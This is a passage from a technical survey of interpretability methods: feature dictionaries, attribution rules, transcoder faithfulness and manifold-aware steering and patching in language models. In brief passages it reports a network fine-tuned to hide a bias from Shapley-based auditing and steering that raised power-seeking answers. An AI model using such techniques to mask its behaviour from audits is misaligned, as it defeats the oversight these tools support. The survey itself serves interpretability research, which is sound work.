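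A test of the method in GPT-2 used five pieces of information that earlier researchers had located inside the model, such as the previous token. The test replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a different input and measured how the effect on the output was distributed across the subspaces. A score near 1 means one subspace produced nearly all of the effect, and 0 means every subspace contributed equally. The learned subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE atoms and 0.21 for a random rotation.

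This evidence is useful because it comes from interventions in a language model, but the lead over the SAE clusters may be overstated. Huang and Hahn reported the best of several training settings, as judged by these same tests. On two of the five tests, the SAE clusters scored higher before corrections for the subspaces' size and variance.

The method also can't represent concepts that share dimensions, because it divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces. In the language models, the smallest starting groups had 32 dimensions, which allows at most 24 subspaces in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The resulting subspaces are correspondingly broad, representing the current token, its position and the topic, so the method is better suited to finding the main variables at a layer than to recovering a weekday circle.

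### Choosing a route

The most direct comparison of regrouping with block sparsity is in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), which also used sums of four factors out of 128, half of them curved. The average R² was:

| Method | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE atoms without regrouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE atoms regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
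| SAE atoms regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovered much of the lost structure, but correlations between factors reduced its advantage. Partial correlation was less affected, perhaps because it controls for the other atoms, as an Ising coupling does. The BSF was unaffected, but its score was well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported on similar data. The comparison again favoured blocks because it provided two per factor, with the correct number active and enough dimensions for the largest factor.

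This adds a test with correlated data, but not one on activations whose structure is in doubt. Much of the other evidence comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Many of the same researchers worked on Ising grouping and BSFs, using similar artificial data for both. The GPT-2 experiments come from Saarland University, but they tested neither method.

For a vision model, a BSF is a reasonable first choice if there is enough compute to train one. For a language model, regrouping an existing SAE is the safer starting point, because Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity doesn't match the structure of language, where features may be hierarchical or extend over time. If a BSF and a regrouped SAE recover the same span, that is better evidence than either result alone. Principal angles can measure how closely the two spans agree without depending on the arbitrary coordinates within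 each span.

A good reconstruction can't settle the choice. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovering a specified structure as a separate goal from reconstruction, and notes that researchers can compare a dictionary with the true one only in artificial data. In a language model, they have to validate each proposed interpretation. They can use the GPT-2 interventions to do this for both routes, because the interventions can score any set of subspaces by its effect on the model's output.

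## Attributing an output to features that overlap

SAE atoms, blocks and subspaces all divide an activation into parts. To say which parts produced a particular output, an investigator also needs a rule for dividing the credit. Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of one answer, and let the activation be a sum of atoms plus the SAE's reconstruction error, x = Σ z_i d_i + e. The usual rule is

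credit of feature i = z_i × (d_i · ∇F(x)).

The gradient ∇F(x) gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation, so d_i · ∇F(x) is the output's slope along direction d_i. A feature's credit is its value times this slope, so a feature with value 2 and slope 0.3 has a credit of 0.6. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient needed for every feature's credit.

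A feature's credit is best read as a prediction of how a specific edit would change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define attribution as the edit's dot product with the gradient, averaged over prompts. Removing the feature subtracts z_i d_i, so the predicted change in the output is the negative of the credit above. They tested these predictions on SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For small steering steps, which add a little of a feature's direction, the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was 1.00. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right for nearly every feature. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

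### Projection is not contribution

The unit directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. The activation x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8) has projections of 2.6 and 2.2 onto them, so the second feature looks nearly as strong as the first, although its coefficient in x is only half as large.

If only these two features are active, an investigator can correct the projections:

z₁ = (2.6 − 0.6 × 2.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 2, and z₂ = (2.2 − 0.6 × 2.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.

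Suppose the output is linear with gradient (1, −0.75). Its slope is 1 along d₁ and 0 along d₂, so the credits are 2 and 0, which add up to the output of 2. Ranking the features by projection would suggest that they matter about equally.

If the gradient is (1, 0) instead, the next layer reads along d₁ and the output is 2.6. The credits are 2 and 0.6. The second feature's 0.6 is interference, but it still belongs in that feature's credit because removing the feature would lower the output by 0.6. Multiplying projections by slopes would give 2.6 and 1.32, which add up to 3.92 instead of 2.6 because they count the overlap more than once.

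Linear probes can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output. When Guo and colleagues removed single SAE features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and probes did so in 17–35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because they read only the last token. They predicted no effect for features that fired only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

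### Credit spread over many atoms

Suppose an SAE has diluted one concept's manifold, so that six atoms are active for it, each with a credit of 0.75. Another concept has one atom with a credit of 3.0. A list that ranks atoms by credit puts the single atom first, although the six together have a credit of 4.5. If the list stops at five entries and other atoms have credits of 1 or 2, the diluted concept may not appear.

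Adding up the credits within each group of atoms before ranking fixes the problem. The sum equals the dot product of the group's total contribution with the gradient, so it doesn't depend on how many atoms share that contribution. The credits need to keep their signs, because three atoms with credits of 0.75 and three with credits of −0.75 have no joint effect to first order, but their absolute values add up to 4.5.

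This repair assumes that the atoms are grouped correctly. If an atom responds to two concepts, all of its credit goes to the one group it is placed in, and a group that is too large includes credit from unrelated atoms. A fair ranking also requires grouping the atoms of every concept, since the atom with a credit of 3.0 may share its concept with other atoms.

Adding credits also assumes that the atoms' effects add up. Suppose the output equals the sum of the six atoms' contributions but can't exceed 3. At a sum of 4.5, the gradient is zero, so all six credits are zero. Removing one atom leaves a sum of 3.75, so the output stays at 3. Removing all six lowers the output to 0, so ablating the whole group reveals an effect that neither the credits nor the single-atom ablations show.

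### Different dictionaries, different credits

How much credit a feature gets depends on the dictionary. An SAE can rebuild the earlier blue square from two atoms, "blue" and "square", or from one combined atom, "blue square". Suppose the output depends only on colour, with a slope of 1 along "blue" and 0 along "square". The two-atom dictionary then gives "blue" a credit of 1 and "square" none. The dictionary with the combined atom gives "blue square" a credit of 1, so a reader might wrongly conclude that shape matters.

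Any dictionary that reconstructs x exactly gives the same total attribution, because Σ z_i (d_i · ∇F) equals x · ∇F. Only how that total is divided among the features depends on the dictionary.

This problem arises in practice because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different atoms. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated an atom, separately ablated its closest match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in a vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions.

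The SAEs with the lowest pass rate had 552 active atoms per token and those with the highest had 76, so differences in density may explain some of the variation. Replacing the match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's atoms added at most 62 passes out of 2,560. But Li always started from a single atom. If two SAEs tile the same circle at different angles, comparing the two whole groups of atoms would be fairer, and nobody has yet reported that test.

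A cheaper check needs no ablation. The squared difference between what two atoms contribute at their own layer, as a share of the first atom's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ the cosine between their values across tokens, and r the ratio of the sizes of those values. Two atoms with c = 0.95, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1 have an error of 0.48. They point almost the same way but are active on different tokens, so they fail a threshold of 0.25. This rule wrongly predicted the outcome of the ablation test for only 23 to 34 pairs out of 2,560 in each setting, though Li devised it after seeing the main results.

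### What the feature is compared with

Any measure of how much a feature contributed to an output compares the model's actual state with a baseline. Three ways of setting the baseline are common: zero ablation sets the feature's value to 0, mean ablation sets it to the feature's average, and resampled ablation takes the value from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that zero is arbitrary, because it isn't necessarily a neutral value for the network.

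The credit an atom receives depends on what replaces its value during ablation. For example, two always-active atoms can capture the circle centred at (2, 2). At the point (3, 2), the first atom has a value of 3. Its average around the circle is 2, and its value at an angle of 135 degrees is 1.29. If the output's slope along this atom is 1, zero ablation gives a credit of 3, mean ablation gives 1, and resampling from the 135-degree point gives 1.71. The credit from zero ablation includes a constant amount that every point on the circle shares. Zero ablation explains why the output differs from what it would be in a state the network may never be in, while resampling explains why it differs from the output on a particular other input.

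All three baselines also move the activation off the circle, which has radius 1, to (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1.29, 2). These points are 2, 0 and 0.71 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that mixing coordinates from two points of a filled disc can give a point √2 radii from the centre. They extended the result to every shape except boxes aligned with the axes. Taking both atoms' values from one other input avoids this problem on a single circle, which is another reason to edit whole groups.

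The choice of baseline can change which attribution method looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods did well when the test swapped in values from another input, but much worse under zero ablation.

The choice between patching and ablation can also change whether a component seems to matter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the effect of patching depends on the difference between a component's values on two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its value on the current input. Suppose a component's value is 0.1 on the current input and 3 on the other, the output changes by 1 for each unit change in the component, and the model's answer leads by a margin of 2. Patching moves the output by 2.9 and can flip the answer, while ablation moves it by only 0.1.

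### Integrated gradients and its path

Integrated gradients avoids the zero credits in the capped example by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline b to the activation x:

credit of coordinate i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x.

With a baseline of zero, the sum of the six atoms grows from 0 to 4.5, and the slope is 1 for the first two-thirds of that increase. Each atom gets 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and the credits add up to 3, the actual difference in output.

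But the straight line may cross regions that natural activations never reach. For example, the line from Monday to Thursday on the weekday circle passes within 0.22 radii of the centre. The model's slopes in such regions affect the credits even if they never affect its ordinary behaviour.

Credits also depend on the path even when the function is smooth. Let F = x₁x₂, with the baseline at (1, 0) and the activation at (0, 1). Along the straight line between them, the credits are −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Along the quarter circle centered at the origin, they are −0.79 and 0.79. Both pairs add up to zero, which is the difference in output.

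Researchers have proposed many other paths, and *FRInGe* (2026) surveys them. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows the shortest path on a manifold learned by a generative model. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives the path from the gradients of the model under study. This method needs no generative model, but it isn't designed to keep the path on the data manifold.

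### Shapley values and the on-manifold debate

Shapley values, which come from game theory, add features one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each feature produces:

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over the sets S that don't contain i.

Here n is the number of features and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the missing features. Off-manifold values (also called interventional or marginal) draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. On-manifold values (conditional or observational) draw them from inputs that match the known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two agree only if the features are independent.

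Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and that both are 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), three models that give the same output on all real data get these credits:

| Model | Off-manifold credits | On-manifold credits |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 11 and −10 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The off-manifold credits in the last row come entirely from inputs such as (1, −1), which never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that adding any expression that is zero on real data to a model doesn't change its behaviour there. They used this to hide a bias by fine-tuning a network that predicted income. Afterwards, the network's off-manifold credit for a person's sex was zero, although it made the same prediction as before in 98.5% of cases. Its on-manifold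 credits were similar before and after fine-tuning.

Another test of outlier detection used artificial data in which five of 20 features always caused the outliers. Off-manifold values failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds with more noise. On-manifold values failed much less often.

The objection to on-manifold values is that they can credit a feature the model ignores, as in the table's first row, where x₂ gets half the credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in a linear model of mortality in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Body mass index received on-manifold credit although the model didn't use it, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

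Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between off-manifold and on-manifold credit depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world. For a question about the model, they changed loan applicants' features in order of credit, and the predicted risk of default fell faster with off-manifold credit than with on-manifold credit. For a question about the world, they looked for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that drove a simulated drug response, and they found more of them using on-manifold credit.

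Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that draws the missing features independently but discards unrealistic combinations. If x₁ and x₂ agree on 90% of inputs and the model is x₁, on-manifold values give credits of 0.6 and 0.4. The compromise gives 1 and 0 if all four combinations count as realistic. But when the features always agree, only matching pairs are realistic, and it gives 0.5 and 0.5. The method needs a classifier to identify realistic inputs, so the credits also depend on the classifier's cutoff.

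On-manifold values have a similar practical weakness. They need the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that errors in the model that estimates this distribution carry over to the values. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instead uses the input's nearest neighbours, measured on the known features, but in high dimensions these neighbours may not be close to the input.

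In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured what fraction of a gradient-based image attribution's length lies along the data manifold, in directions that lead to other realistic images. For digits on a 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 pixels, a random vector scores about √(10/1024), or 0.1. Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on all six datasets, and people found the parts along the manifold more structured. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that these parts can still be irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

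Human ratings don't settle the debate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that samples every missing feature independently, even though independent sampling makes unrealistic inputs more common.

Off-manifold credit is better suited to claims about what a network uses. If later layers use "December" but not "Christmas", on-manifold credit would still give "Christmas" a share. When using off-manifold credit, the investigator has to keep the edits realistic in other ways, such as by replacing a concept's whole contribution with one from a similar input.

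### Similar features with different effects

Two active features can seem similar but affect a model's output differently. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic described two "green" features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both fired on similar text and directly promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

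These features came from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it models a computation rather than an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Researchers link transcoder features into attribution graphs, like the one for line breaks in the worked case below.

To tell similar features apart, Anthropic used a measure called TWERA to rank the later features that each one connects to. TWERA multiplies the weight between two features by a statistic of how they fire together, much as effective interference combines geometry with joint activity. The feature that had no effect was connected to features for colour codes. Suppressing it did change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?", from the code for green to the code for blue.

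A larger test used ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with a score of 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 expected by chance. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.446 when it also saw the words each feature promotes. It scored 0.381 with the activating texts and the downstream features, and 0.355 with all three. Downstream connections seem to help, but ten groups are few, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Researchers can use the ranking to choose which features to test by intervention.

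### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's output almost perfectly and still misrepresent how the layer computes it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these two features for each coordinate. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and outputs p, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty in training than three. The layer processes p the same way as any other input.

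The extra feature has the form p · ReLU(λ p·x − b). With λ = 1 and b = 2, it maps the input p exactly to p. If the second input then falls from 1 to 0.5, the real layer lowers only its second output, but the extra feature lowers the first three outputs to 0.5. An attribution through the extra feature therefore assigns part of the first output to the second and third inputs, which don't affect that output in the real layer.

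To remedy this, Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians of the real layer and the transcoder, which are tables of the slopes of every output with respect to every input. At p, the real layer's Jacobian has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, while the extra feature adds nonzero off-diagonal entries between the first three coordinates. Penalising the difference during training removed the extra feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real networks, because superposition adds small slopes that don't correspond to the features of interest. A transcoder may also learn to manipulate its slopes.

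In Olah's terms, replacing a manifold with many separate features is a failure of simplicity rather than faithfulness, because the explanation is longer but still correct. This holds for the full list of credits, but if an investigator keeps only the features with the most credit, the dilution of credit across the manifold's features can also make the conclusion wrong.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model built from logical operations. Cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There is also preliminary evidence from language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

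### Checks for an attribution

An attribution that passes these checks is much harder to explain away:

1. **Add up the credits.** Together with the credit of the SAE's reconstruction error, they should match the difference in output from the baseline. A large mismatch suggests saturation or strong curvature. A large credit for the error means that the named features leave out much of what matters.
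2. **Predict, then ablate.** Record the predicted sign and size of each effect before removing the feature on new prompts. Include some features with low credit, because saturation can hide important ones.
3. **Ablate groups.** Compare each group with random groups that have the same number of atoms and fire about as often.
4. **Change the baseline.** If the leading features differ between mean and resampled ablation, report both results and the comparison each one makes.
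5. **Change the dictionary.** Repeat the attribution with an SAE from another seed. For a manifold, compare the groups' summed credits rather than single atoms.
6. **Perturb the inputs to the explanation.** Change one input slightly, as in the absolute-value example, and check that the real layer and its replacement respond alike.

Even an ablation or patch with the predicted effect may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. On a pronoun task, successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful ones did, so distance from the manifold was a misleading warning sign. A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal range and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This test was unreliable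 when every neuron in the pathway stayed within its normal range.

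## Steering and patching where manifolds overlap

An interpretation of a feature predicts what changing that feature will do. If a plane in activation space encodes the weekday, moving an activation from Monday to Thursday within that plane should make the model answer as though the day were Thursday, without changing its answers about the month. Researchers test such predictions by steering, which moves an activation by a chosen vector or along a chosen path, and by patching, which overwrites all or part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input.

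A successful intervention is good evidence only if the network processes the changed activation the same way it processes activations it produces itself. Curved manifolds make this harder to achieve with steering, and manifolds that share dimensions make it harder with both steering and patching.

### Why a straight path fails on a curve

Linear steering, the most common kind, adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two values of a concept. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint is 0.62 from the centre for days two steps apart and 0.90 for neighbours, so short straight steps stay close to the circle.

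The line also passes the days in between at an uneven pace. Tuesday is the nearest day for a third of the arc but only 14% of the line, where the radius is 0.36 or less. If the model answered with the nearest day, its answer would be Monday for the first 36% of the line, change quickly to Tuesday and then Wednesday, and stay on Thursday for the rest.

A difference vector also works only from the starting point it was computed for. The vector that takes Monday exactly to Thursday takes Friday to a point 2.8 radii from the centre of the circle, at an angle halfway between Thursday and Friday. A concept whose values lie on a straight line doesn't have this problem.

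The shape of the path matters for intermediate values and partial changes. An investigator who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday can use either the line or the arc, because both end at the same point.

### Steering along the fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested both kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B, using the curves they had fitted at layer 28 for weekdays, months, letters and ages. The model had to answer simple addition questions, such as which letter comes two after M. For up to 50 pairs of values per task, they placed 50 points along the fitted curve and 50 along the straight line. They inserted each point at the last token of 16 randomly chosen prompts and averaged the resulting output probabilities.

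Steering along the curve moved probability through the intermediate values in order. Linear steering made probability jump between non-adjacent values, an effect called "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single value of the concept.

To measure how natural these outputs were, they fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, through the model's average output distributions for each answer. The distance between a steered output p and an output q on this curve is

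distance = −log Σ √(p_i q_i), summed over the possible answers.

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical. It is 0.11 between a 90–10 split over two days and an even split over the same days. The total for a path is the sum of the distances from each of its 50 outputs to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold.

| Result | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
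| Total distance, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, R² of the optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, R² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with behaviour distances, along the manifold | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with behaviour distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

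Linear steering's totals are on average about 2.8 times as large as manifold steering's, but the practical difference varies. For ages, the average distance per point is 0.27 with linear steering and 0.10 with manifold steering, which correspond to Σ √(p_i q_i) values of 0.76 and 0.90. For weekdays, the Σ √(p_i q_i) values are 0.98 and 0.99, so most of linear steering's outputs are close to natural, although those near the midpoint could be further from natural than the average.

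This measure also counts every point on the behaviour manifold as natural, including mixtures of Tuesday and Wednesday that the model may never produce for a real question. Gupta and colleagues found signs that the gaps between days are off-manifold in the same model. So for weekdays, the steering result is better evidence that the days are in order than that they form a continuous curve.

### Starting from behaviour

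In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether natural outputs lead back to the activation curve. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and could change the first 32 principal components. They then measured how closely the optimised path followed the fitted activation curve, ignoring directions in which that curve barely extends.

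On all four tasks, the optimised paths were closer to the curve than the straight lines were, though the match for ages was only moderate. This is stronger evidence than the distance correlations, which partly reflect how the curves were constructed.

But the outputs alone don't determine the path. On every task except weekdays, the researchers penalised activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, because the optimiser could otherwise drift towards a shortcut with very large activations. The network can therefore produce natural-looking outputs from unnatural activations, which is a general problem for interventions.

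### Two coordinates and a video model

The method also worked on a surface with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, and it learned from this which words were neighbours. They fitted a surface to the activations and steered along one coordinate at a time, which moved the predicted position vertically with little horizontal change, or horizontally with little vertical change. Under linear steering, the predicted position again jumped between the endpoints. Distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behaviour surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

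They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly uphill, while linear steering gave blurred frames or an ambiguous position. The distance correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. These numbers are weaker evidence than the frames because the researchers calculated "behaviour" in this experiment from an activation's distances to points on the activation curve, which guaranteed much of the agreement.

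In all these tasks, the output directly names or shows the concept's value. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to refusal or sycophancy, or to whole passages of text.

### The shape of the path or the amount replaced

In the language-model comparison, manifold steering replaced only the 64 leading principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced all 4,096 dimensions. Some of the difference in naturalness could therefore come from how much of the original activation each method replaced.

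In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) compared linear and spline steering within the same 64 dimensions on versions of the four tasks, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On weekdays, the distance from natural outputs on their scale was 0.1014 for linear steering and 0.1011 for the spline. Linear steering did slightly better on months and ages, and the spline did slightly better on letters.

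This near-tie doesn't settle the question either, because neither method steered well. In the weekday task, a day was the most likely next token at only 4–5% of the points, and only 29% of paths ended with the target as the top answer. Two paths that barely control the output will get similar scores whatever their shapes. A fair test would run each path twice, once replacing 64 dimensions and once replacing all 4,096, in a setup where the endpoints reliably produce the target.

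Oozeer and colleagues also proposed a method that needs neither labelled prompts nor a known order. They train an encoder so that distances between encoded activations match differences between the model's output distributions. The method then searches for the shortest path between two activations, meaning the one that changes the output least along the way. It assumes the investigator can list the concept's possible answers, and it needs a separate encoder for each concept.

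On weekdays and months, Oozeer and colleagues' method cut the distance from natural outputs to 0.0085 and 0.0456, compared with about 0.10 and 0.11 for the better of the two baselines. On letters and ages, its distance was larger than that of both baselines, although it put more probability on the target in every task. The comparison is again uneven, because they replaced all 4,096 dimensions with their method and only 64 with the baselines. Their encoders trained on 64 dimensions steered no better than a straight line. They acknowledge the mismatch and list the missing control as follow-up work.

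### When steering the mean changes the spread

Side effects are easier to measure when the output has two numerical properties. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 while the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve.

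They then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Steering along a straight path made the predictions much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following a spline through the average activations largely avoided this, but it requires examples with intermediate means. Steering with linear probes trained for different means kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

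The wider spread is an unintended change, but it doesn't prove the activations were unnatural. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's own predictions also became more spread out before they settled. The natural path between two beliefs can differ from the path that holds everything else fixed, so an investigator should decide in advance which to follow.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation doesn't reproduce the surface on which both vary. The additive mixture of manifolds fails here, so changing one concept's contribution while keeping the other's fixed may not give a natural activation. Their experiments used only numerical prompts, and it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary text.

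### Where linear steering is enough

Behavioural traits are harder to arrange along a curve because they often have no ordered values. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses examples with and without a trait. The method maps activations to a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, takes a straight step there, and approximately maps the result back. It then restores the part of the original activation that the mapping couldn't represent. The method assumes that a low-degree polynomial captures the relevant curvature and that there are enough examples to fit it. The experiments used 8,000–10,000 generated conversations per dataset.

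On artificial data, linear steering performed about as well as the curved method when curvature was low, but deteriorated badly when curvature was high. On real traits, the curved method did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but linear steering was better for corrigibility, humour, rudeness and excitement. For rudeness, linear steering raised the judge's score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for the curved method. These scores measure only the intended trait, so they don't show which method had fewer side effects.

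Raval and colleagues also measure curvature by dividing distances along a learned surface by straight-line distances between the encoded points. This ratio can be misleading, because a decoder that simply doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even for a flat surface. Comparing the two methods on held-out prompts is a more direct way to choose between them.

Linear steering can be unreliable even when every concept has a straight direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep linear concept directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular. For each prompt, they define an axis from the original activation to one that expresses the desired concept. The part of a steering vector perpendicular to this axis may help or hinder steering, depending on which other concepts it changes.

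We can't tell from the axis alone which concepts those are. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many combinations of concepts give the same difference.

In tests with 100 concepts, reducing the part perpendicular to the axis meant that stronger steering was needed to produce the desired concept, but it also kept the text coherent for longer. Prompts with similar difference vectors didn't need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). Gao and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the lack of correlation has many possible explanations, including curvature, since the Monday-to-Thursday vector also works for one starting day and fails for another.

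On current evidence, a straight step is a sensible default when the change is small, when the concept is either on or off, or when only the endpoint matters. It still needs testing on many prompts.

### Editing one concept without changing another

Suppose again that the weekday circle lies in the first two dimensions and the month circle in the last two, so they share the second. "Monday in January" has the activation (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0), and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43, 0). Overwriting the weekday plane with Thursday gives (−0.90, 0.43, 0), which has the right day but no longer includes January.

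Adding Thursday minus Monday instead gives (−0.90, 1.43, 0), which is exactly Thursday plus January. This edit requires knowing the original day, and it works only if the day and month contributions are additive. Patching the whole weekday plane is therefore not always safer than adding a vector, even when the plane is correct.

A linear probe may still show a side effect. "Monday in April" is (1, 0, 1), and its projection onto the month plane is exactly April. After the correct edit to Thursday, the activation is (−0.90, 0.43, 1), and the month nearest to its projection is March. But an unedited "Thursday in April" has the same activation in this model, so later layers may have learned to decode April from it. A better test is to compare the month the model gives after the edit with the month it gives for an unedited "Thursday in April" prompt.

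Features are easier to change one at a time when they are nearly perpendicular. Adding 5 units along one feature changes the projection onto another by 3 if the cosine between them is 0.6, and by 0.25 if it is 0.05. Training an extractor to keep its features nearly perpendicular can therefore reduce side effects on linear readouts.

Even when features are nearly perpendicular, small overlaps with thousands of others can add up. In experiments by Costa and Tolooshams, the SAE design that made frequently co-active atoms nearly perpendicular also reconstructed activations less accurately than looser designs. Making the directions for related values perpendicular can destroy their order. If seven weekday directions are perpendicular and have length 1, every pair is about 1.41 apart, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than Thursday is. Features that are perpendicular at one layer can still interact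 in later non-linear layers.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching a subspace can produce exactly the predicted output even when the network doesn't use that subspace to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. For an input x, let

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 2h₂ + h₃.

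The output always equals x, which reaches it only through the third neuron. The first neuron also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

We can now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the component of h along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 3. The patch adds 1 to each of the first two neurons, giving h = (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3. The patch took information from the disconnected neuron and put it into the dormant one, so the diagonal only appears to carry x to the output.

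Patching the first two neurons in full gives h = (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, even though patching one direction within the pair has the full effect. This is a warning sign that the direction may not carry the information, since patching a component that does should still change the output when the patch includes its neighbours.

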